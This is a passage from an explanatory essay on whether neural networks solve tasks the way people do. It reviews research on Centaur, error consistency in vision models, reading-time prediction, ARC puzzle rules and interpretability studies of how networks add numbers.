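Futrell and Mahowald also describe experiments in which networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" A learner could get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking can swim", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" In 2018, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks learned a rule based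 on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

So more than one solution can fit the same examples, and the training objective can affect which one a network finds. Contravariance is a good reason to lower the 0.6 when a test is varied enough that simpler methods fail. Whether simpler methods fail on an exam depends more on how its questions vary than on how difficult people find them.

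### Training a model to predict people

A model that predicts people's choices, including their poor ones, might seem more likely to share their process than one that only scores well on tests. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on more than 10 million choices from over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* says the experiments covered topics from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. In that title, Helmholtz Munich infers a human-like process from Centaur's predictions of people's choices.

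Each transcript describes in words the instructions a participant received, what appeared on each trial, which key the person pressed and what happened next. Centaur was trained only to predict the keypresses. It then predicted the choices of participants it hadn't seen, generally better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that an earlier version of the paper called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published version made a more modest claim. He considers Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

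Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the transcripts for the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. They deleted the instructions in one version and replaced them in another with an instruction to always output the letter J. In both cases, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the sequence of keypresses, Centaur still did better than those models on two tasks. They concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

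The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur had to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed the participant often pressing something else. A person making the same predictions would soon ignore the instruction too. Deleting the instructions still leaves descriptions of the trials and their outcomes, from which a reader could often work out the task.

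The version with only keypresses is more informative, because it doesn't include the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models without any task information. Someone who has pressed the same key six times may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about. But Centaur did better with the full transcripts than with any of Liu and Ding's altered ones, so it was using more than the previous keypresses.

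Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions when it published its account of the criticism, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that tests on four tasks didn't refute the wider programme, but did shift the burden of proof onto its supporters. In 2026 many of Centaur's developers published *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which found that the further training given to chat assistants makes them match human behaviour less well. This finding doesn't show whether Centaur uses its instructions.

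The fullest test since then comes from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. They removed different kinds of information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how much predictive ability eight of the models kept:

retention = (loss from guessing − loss after removal) ÷ (loss from guessing − loss with full transcript)

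The loss is the same kind of penalty that language models are trained to minimize. With two options, guessing gives a loss of about 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.50 with the full transcript and 0.53 without the instructions, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.19 to 0.16, so it retains about 84% of that advantage. A negative figure means it does worse than guessing.

| What the model received | Average retention |
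|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Vague descriptions, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Little more than the past choices | −26% |

Removing the instructions made predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But on average, past choices alone were not enough for accurate predictions, and the models depended heavily on what participants had seen and been told. Performance may have collapsed partly because the masked transcripts looked unlike anything in training. But a separate test supports the same conclusion. Shuffling earlier trials barely affected predictions in an experiment where the trials were unrelated, but did affect them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

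These results count against the idea that such models only continue a sequence of keypresses, though Oh and Gobet tested their own models and not Centaur itself. All fourteen models beat the best model without this training on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Oh and Gobet recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how far their own theories fall short. They don't regard the models themselves as theories of how people choose.

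A model can use the same information as people but may use it differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which people make two choices in a row. Suppose a participant picks spaceship A, which usually flies to the red planet but this time lands on the green one, where the participant finds treasure. Someone acting out of habit picks A again because it led to a reward, while someone who plans picks B because it usually flies to the green planet. People vary in how much they rely on habit and planning, and Centaur's simulated choices reproduce that variation. The paper still does not credit Centaur with planning, because the model has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by where each spaceship usually goes.

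That verdict is premature, since nobody writes explicit mechanisms into a network and a planning procedure could exist unlabelled among its weights. The choices alone can't settle the matter, but other measurements can help, as Pylyshyn's tests would suggest. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. Centaur's developers trained it to match people's choices, so we would expect its choices to match whether or not it shares people's process. A match in something they hadn't trained it on would be better evidence.

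### Does an unlike process mean no real ability?

People also make the opposite inference, that a network which doesn't work as we do can't really have an ability we have. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, identify two mistakes of this kind. Both depend on the distinction between performance, how well a system does on a particular test, and competence, its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a competent student who is nervous can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily doubt that a language model's good result shows competence, but seldom doubt that a bad result shows incompetence.

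They call the first mistake auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed because of something other than the ability under test. For instance, a researcher might ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". A model that follows the grammar itself may still fail because it is bad at answering questions about grammar. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank instead compared the probabilities models gave the two sentences, and this often gave better results.

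People and models may also be tested under different conditions. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Other failures come from limits on computation. An experimental model that can repeat its internal steps had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. A network can also contain a sound general method and still fail because another process, such as recall of memorised answers, overrides that method's output.

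This reasoning could excuse any failure, and critics can fairly say that an ability which disappears whenever conditions change isn't much of an ability. Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only if the obstacle lowers performance and is separate in principle from the ability. This can be hard to judge. Models can solve analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used a rearranged alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. That excuses the failure only if keeping track of an unfamiliar order isn't part of analogical reasoning, which we can't tell from the scores. We would learn more by giving the model help with counting and seeing whether the difficulty goes away.

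Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because it uses a different method from people. They argue that a network that has learned a general way of adding numbers can add, even if no person adds that way. Critics may object that human thought is the only undisputed example we have. Millière and Rathkopf reply that it is a sensible place to start looking but not a requirement, and that the test should be whether the method works on new problems.

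By that standard, a table of memorised sums isn't competence at addition, because it can't answer a sum that isn't in the table, as Millière and Rathkopf explain in a preprint of the paper. Block's machine is a harder case, because its table covers every conversation that can take place within the hour. No hour-long test could expose it, so a critic who denies that it is intelligent has to consider how it works. The critic can still object that it stores every conversation separately and would have no reply to a remark in the sixty-first minute, without requiring that it work like a person.

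## Do networks find the same things hard and make the same mistakes as people?

If a network solves a task the way people do, it should find the same items hard and get roughly the same ones wrong. If its effort varies, it should use more on the items that take people longer. Researchers have looked for such matches in vision, reading, reasoning and abstract puzzles. Counting how often a person and a network agree isn't enough, because two systems that are usually right will agree most of the time whatever methods they use.

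### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 photographs and get 900 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Counting both cases as agreement, they should agree on 82%. Error consistency measures how far their actual agreement exceeds that figure, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

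κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If they agree on 85% of the photographs, they share 25 mistakes, and κ is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. κ would be 0 if they shared 10 mistakes, the number expected by chance, and 1 if they shared all 100.

This measure doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and the network calls it a chair, that still counts as agreement. A low κ is therefore good evidence that two systems find different images hard, but two systems with a high κ could still make quite different mistakes.

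In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann found that the errors of vision networks of the time matched people's errors only slightly more often than chance would predict. The networks' errors closely matched one another's, even when their designs differed.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and other colleagues had already found one reason for the mismatch. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), they made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard vision network, chose it about 22% of the time. People who predicted the network's answers by imagining themselves in its place would usually have been wrong.

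The researchers then trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose the shape about 81% of the time. This kind of network had always been able to use shape, but ordinary photographs hadn't required it, since a patch of grey wrinkled skin is usually enough to identify an elephant.

Later networks came closer to people on this test without training on repainted photographs. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time. Another group turned Imagen, a Google image generator, into a classifier that chose the shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do.

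Networks' errors have been slower to match people's. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they failed on different images than people did. Training on more data often brought their errors closer to people's. Imagen's errors in 2023 were closer still, but a preference for shape isn't enough to close the gap.

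### When is a comparison fair?

The conditions of a test may also make a network fail where people succeed. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats in the air. They seem to know that objects fall, and to drop toys because they can't control their hands well. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines as careful as this research on babies.

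One way to compare networks and people more fairly is to give the network a person's limits. A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person sees the image on a screen, through imperfect eyes. This difference matters for the tiny changes to photographs that many researchers took as proof that networks process images in a completely different way, like the change that makes a network label a panda a gibbon. Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that also looked dog-like to people, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too.

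Researchers can also give people the same limits as the machine. A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can't describe an image as "some grey bars that look a bit like a crossword". Firestone's example is his experiment with Zhenglong Zhou, in which people guessed a network's labels, though the later reanalysis weakened its results. Even two people who see something the same way can give different answers. Asked what Michelangelo's *David* is, one might say "man" and the other "marble".

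If neither approach works, researchers can give each system the version of the task that suits it. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy falls sharply if the patch shrinks slightly. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which had been chosen by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues instead chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also fell sharply. This removed the supposed difference in how people and networks recognise objects, although the two still relied on different parts of the picture.

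Some differences remain even after such adjustments. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine vision networks to tell whether two abstract shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than chance. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. People find all three judgements easy. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the networks' failure, so Firestone considers it a real difference in ability. His conclusion applies to the vision networks of that period, which were designed differently from today's language models.

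### Comparing networks with real people

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accuses critics of neural networks of "anthropofabulation", which means judging a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics say, for instance, that networks are black boxes and that they exploit flaws in how they are scored. Buckner replies that people often can't explain their decisions either and are notorious for chasing rewards in ways nobody intended.

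Buckner is less convincing on the amount of data that networks need. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that people learn from more examples than common sense supposes. That may be true, but in this case the extra examples would have to make up for a 2,000-to-one difference in games played.

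Buckner argues that some popular arguments against deep similarity between networks and people are unfair, but he isn't trying to prove that the similarity exists. His objection doesn't apply to error consistency, because it compares networks' answers with those that real people gave, including their mistakes. But it still matters which people the researchers choose. Firestone points out that a small child would probably do badly on a test of how closely a system's behaviour matches adults', despite having a human brain.

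Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, therefore made a wider range of comparisons, testing more than 200 networks alongside macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Each task was to choose which of several pictures matched a given one. The match could depend on what the pictures showed, how regular a shape was, or how several things were related.

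As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys moved further from those of human adults. Li and colleagues suggest that networks that don't behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. But networks and monkeys can differ from adults in different ways, so this suggestion needs evidence that the networks make the same mistakes as monkeys or children. Li and colleagues also found similarities between the networks' internal representations and those of all the human groups, but systems with similar representations can still use them differently.

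### Better predictions, less human reading

Reading lets researchers compare effort word by word, because people read predictable words faster. Psychologists measure how unpredictable a word is by its surprisal, the same −log₂ penalty used to compute a model's perplexity. Researchers test a model by checking how much the surprisal it assigns to each word improves predictions of people's reading times based on simpler information about the word.

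In early studies, the models that best predicted the next word also best explained people's reading times. Oh and Linzen report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship has reversed since about 2022. They used two sets of data, one from people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story and one from people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In both, models explained reading times better as their predictions improved, but only up to a point, after which they did worse. An earlier paper by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler put that point at about two billion tokens of training text, a tiny fraction of Llama 3's 15 trillion.

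Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. Language models retain far more of their training text than people retain of what they read. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers don't know or have forgotten where he was born. For names like this, reading times predicted from larger models fell further below people's actual times than those predicted from smaller models.

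Models can also use earlier parts of the same text without forgetting them. When a passage repeats, they can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", while models predict much less difficulty than readers have. Someone who assumes that a model stumbles over this sentence too is attributing to it a limit of human memory that it doesn't have.

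If memory is the cause, weakening a model's memory should make it match people better, and several studies have found that it does. Models explained reading times better when researchers let them see only the last few words or made them give recent words more weight. But Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts rather than experiments that vary what readers know or have to remember. Part of the mismatch may also have a simpler cause, since spreading a model's probabilities more evenly over possible next words improves its match with people without changing its memory.

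Another difference appears when people have to go back. NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, describes an eye-tracking study of sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Most readers first assume that the hiker came across a dog, and have to think again when they reach "was". Language models predicted fairly well how long people paused at an unexpected word if they then kept reading forwards. They did much worse at predicting when people would look back:

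| Effect of the misleading beginning | People | Largest prediction from any model |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in looking back from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time spent rereading | 584 milliseconds | 29 milliseconds |

Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may be able to keep several interpretations of a sentence open at once. If so, it has less need to go back, and its probabilities show little of the confusion that makes people do so. This is a problem when developers use one model to stand in for a person while testing another, because the simulated user may have no trouble with wording that would confuse a real one. The NSF article gives the example of shelf-mounting instructions that don't make clear whether to drill before or after locating a wall stud.

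### Do models think longer about the same problems?

Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of models' chains of thought with people's response times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They used reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. Within a kind, problems that took people longer also tended to get longer chains of thought. The pattern also held between kinds. Arithmetic had short response times and short chains of thought, and the grid puzzles had the longest of both.

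This match is more surprising than Centaur's, because Centaur's developers trained it to predict people's choices, whereas nobody trained these models to match people's response times. But some correlation is likely whatever method a model uses, because almost any method takes more steps on bigger problems. Long multiplication takes 4 single-digit multiplications for two 2-digit numbers and 16 for two 4-digit numbers. A calculator that works in binary needs about 7 binary digits for each 2-digit number and 14 for each 4-digit number, so its steps also increase about fourfold, from 49 to 196. Its timings would correlate well with a schoolchild's even though the two use different procedures.

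A stricter test would use problems of the same size that people find unequally difficult. Many people can work out 25 × 36 quickly by taking a quarter of 36 and multiplying by 100, but there is no such trick for 27 × 38. If a model's chains of thought were also shorter for the problems with tricks, that would be better evidence that its methods were similar to people's. The length of a chain of thought also depends on developers' choices, such as whether training penalises long answers, but this affects comparisons between models more than comparisons between problems given to the same model.

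The grid puzzles are especially useful for comparing mistakes as well as effort. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 puzzles each and recorded every change they made to their answers. People took longer to start on the harder puzzles. When they got one wrong, they often submitted the same wrong answer as other people, so their errors weren't just carelessness. We might expect a model that understood the puzzles as people do to make some of the same mistakes.

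### Right answers by unintended rules

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, each pairing a grid of coloured squares with a transformed version of it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around ideas that people seem to acquire very early, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

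ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave its 480 test grids to three reasoning models released that year. They asked each model for its rule as well as its answer, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier study.

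In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The solvers gave these rules, shortened here:

| Solver | Stated rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
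| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

A rule is incorrect if it doesn't fit all the demonstrations, and unintended if it fits them but relies on something the puzzle wasn't about. Gemini's rule mentions colour numbers because the models received each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. The rule happened to fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In other puzzles, unintended rules led to right answers, so checking only the answers wouldn't reveal them.

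Two members of the team checked each rule, and a separate test found that annotators working independently agreed about 85% of the time. These are the results with digits as input for the models, which could also run Python code, and pictures for people:

| Solver | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% |
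| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people but was much more likely to give a rule that missed the point. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules also differed from the models' in their wording. People more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

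When the models received pictures instead of digits, their scores fell sharply, to 29% for o3, 7% for Claude and 6% for Gemini. They gave the intended rule more often than the right answer, with o3 giving it for 40% of the test grids, Gemini for 24% and Claude for 14%. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so some failures came from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding the puzzle. The scores therefore overstated the models' ability at this kind of reasoning with digits and understated it with pictures.

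By Firestone's standard, the main comparison isn't quite fair, since people saw pictures and the models were given digits. A person given only rows of digits might also start sorting colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had treated high scores on the digit version as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that their own results undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits.

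They also tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, with the digits replaced by symbols such as "?" and "&". Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles, and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles hadn't changed, so the model must have relied partly on the familiar digits. Symbols may also split into tokens differently from digits, which could make the grids harder to read even for a model that wasn't taking shortcuts.

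Beger and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how hard concepts were for the models and how hard they were for people. People got 89% of the tasks about cleaning up a messy pattern right, while o3 got 47%. On counting tasks, people got 61% right and o3 got 80%. Cleaning up a pattern means reproducing nearly the whole grid, and the models were generally bad at producing complicated grids, a difficulty that a person copying a grid with an editing tool would hardly notice. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a short row of squares.

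### Does the rule carry over?

The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that models' answers agreed with their stated rules in more than 90% of cases, but a model could reach an answer one way and then give a different rule that fits it. When the researchers ran the same 48 tests three times, a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs only a little over half the time. Researchers can avoid relying on a model's description of its rule by testing what the model can do with a rule.

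In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five newer models such tests on 400 ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, pick out the examples that followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them.

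Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests in a row. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also affected which puzzles the models passed. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Models also often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it, which is more revealing. But Buckner's objection applies here, because the researchers expect a person who has understood a rule to pass all the tests but didn't give people the tests.

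Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked whether models could apply the same rule repeatedly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, far more than the original ConceptARC, and tested models whose weights are publicly available. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

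If the model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, less often than it did. So it handled some rules reliably, but in many other puzzles it got only some of the grids right, which a solver who had grasped the rule should seldom do. Some of these failures may be slips in writing out large grids. The puzzles weren't impossible, since in 69% of them at least one model had solved each of the ten grids.

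The models did worst on puzzles that required comparing, ordering or counting. Qwen3.5-27B got 36% of the "same and different" grids right, compared with 83% of those about finding a centre. This resembles the failures of the older vision networks, but on the original ConceptARC, o3 had scored 83% on "same and different" and people 68%. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people on the new puzzles, so people might find these comparisons hard too. The form of the answer may also matter. In the original counting puzzles, the answer was usually a separate bar, while in the new ones it was a set of coloured stripes over the grid.

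Scores on the standard puzzles have kept rising. Since July 2026, the best models have scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.2 scored about 23% in the digit test. The figures on unintended rules come from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may not apply to these newer models. Harder and more varied puzzles also leave fewer shortcuts that work. But ARC-AGI-2 scores, like those on the original puzzles, count only right answers. To find out whether the new models rely on the intended ideas, researchers would need to give both the models and people the symbol test, the repeated grids and the five extra tasks.

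## What do networks compute on the way to a right answer?

Errors, effort and stated rules are indirect evidence of a method. With a network, researchers can also read every activation and change it mid-calculation, which nobody can do with a person. In ablation, they switch off part of the network and see what it gets wrong. In patching, they copy activations from a run on one problem into a run on another and see whether the answer changes to match the first problem. Addition is convenient for comparing networks with people because most people learned the same method at school: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens.

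### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In their version, totals wrapped round at 113 instead of 12, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

The network soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, so it had evidently memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also got almost all the other sums right. Its score on the training sums was perfect before and after, so nobody could tell from that score that a general method had replaced a memorised list.

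In the general method, the network places the numbers round a circle and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock each hour is worth 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the point's coordinates on the circle. For 10 these are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

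cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point with these coordinates is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 1, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

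The gap between 1 and 0.87 is small, and on a single circle of 113 numbers the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. Suppose our clock had a second face on which each hour is worth 150°. The neighbours 0 and 2 would each score −0.87 on that face, which cancels their 0.87 on the first. The right answer would total 2, and the best wrong answer would total 1.

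Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five circles' frequencies from its calculations, but did slightly better than before when they removed all the other frequencies instead. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats it as established that networks trained on this task turn addition into rotation.

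People also use clocks to think about this kind of sum, but they don't multiply sines and cosines. To work out when a three-hour meeting that starts at ten will end, someone probably counts up from ten, or adds to get 13 and subtracts 12.

### A second method with the same score

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to a different method on the same training sums. These networks also put the numbers on circles, but instead of rotating one number by the other they take the point halfway between the two. On a 12-hour clock it works like this:

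| Numbers | Right answer | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 3 and 10 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

The first three pairs have the same sum, and their halfway points all lie on one line through the centre, since 15° and 195° are opposite directions. Each possible answer has its own line. The network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the halfway point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

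The last two rows show the weakness of this method. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the complete network got them all right.

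Networks using either the clock or the pizza method can be perfectly accurate, so the researchers distinguished them by how strongly they favoured the right answer. This depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle only if the network uses the pizza method. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers, and the clock formula for about 75%. This test resembles Pylyshyn's proposal to compare which problems take a system longer, but it uses the network's confidence instead of its speed.

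Which method a network learned depended largely on attention. The clock method multiplies values from the two numbers, which attention makes easy, while the pizza method only drops minus signs, which the network's ordinary units can do. When the researchers gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock. Some networks used other methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%.

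*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks still share one abstract algorithm. That may be true at a coarse enough level of description, as with the binary calculator and the schoolchild. But these networks combined two numbers in different ways even though they had similar designs and learned the same task from the same sums. A person has much less in common with any of these networks than they have with each other. Supporters of the convergence argument can reply that modular addition is easy, and that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways.

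### Numbers on a spiral

Those networks only did addition, while a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models that answer sums such as 36 + 59 in a single forward pass. The models answered between 77% and 98% of sums correctly for numbers below 100.

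They found that the models represent a number's size along a line and its place in several repeating cycles on circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. With only the line and the circle of ten, the numbers would climb like the steps of a spiral staircase, and 46 would be directly above 36, one turn higher. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full arrangement a helix. For a number *a*, it consists of nine values:

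*a*, and for each cycle length *T*, cos(360° × *a* ÷ *T*) and sin(360° × *a* ÷ *T*)

Adding two numbers' angles on the circle of ten gives the last digit of their sum. Each unit is 36°, so the number 36 is at 216°, the same place as 6, and 59 is at 324°, the same place as 9. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the place of 5. A full turn ends where it started, so there is nothing to carry. The line and the circle of a hundred provide the number's size.

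To test whether the models used the helix, researchers gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, a sum with its first number changed. They replaced the activations for that number with the ones the helix predicts for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 when they patched in the real activations for the original number and 3.1 when they used a polynomial fit with the same number of terms.

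GPT-J does the addition in stages across its 28 layers. A few parts of the attention steps, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle stage uses the same identities as the clock, but they couldn't isolate the calculation, so their evidence is stronger for that stage's inputs and outputs than for the calculation itself.

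Ordinary decimal notation has much the same structure as the models' representation of numbers, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred. The models probably picked up these cycles because people write numbers that way. So their representation has something in common with ours, even if their way of combining numbers doesn't.

### A collection of rules of thumb

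Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had examined some of the same models and reached a less tidy conclusion. They found that about 200 individual units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of a model's accuracy on arithmetic. Many of these units were active for a simple pattern in the numbers. In Llama 3-8B, for example, one unit was highly active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range.

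The sum 226 − 68 activates this unit along with many others. Suppose a second unit favours answers from 140 to 160 and a third favours answers that end in 8. Each supports many wrong answers, but only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They argue that the models neither follow a single algorithm nor look up memorised sums.

They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such pattern. That figure depends on how they defined a match, which required only a 60% overlap between the sums that activated a unit and the sums that fitted the pattern. Still, about 45% of the important units for each operation were unique to it, which is hard to reconcile with one general procedure for arithmetic.

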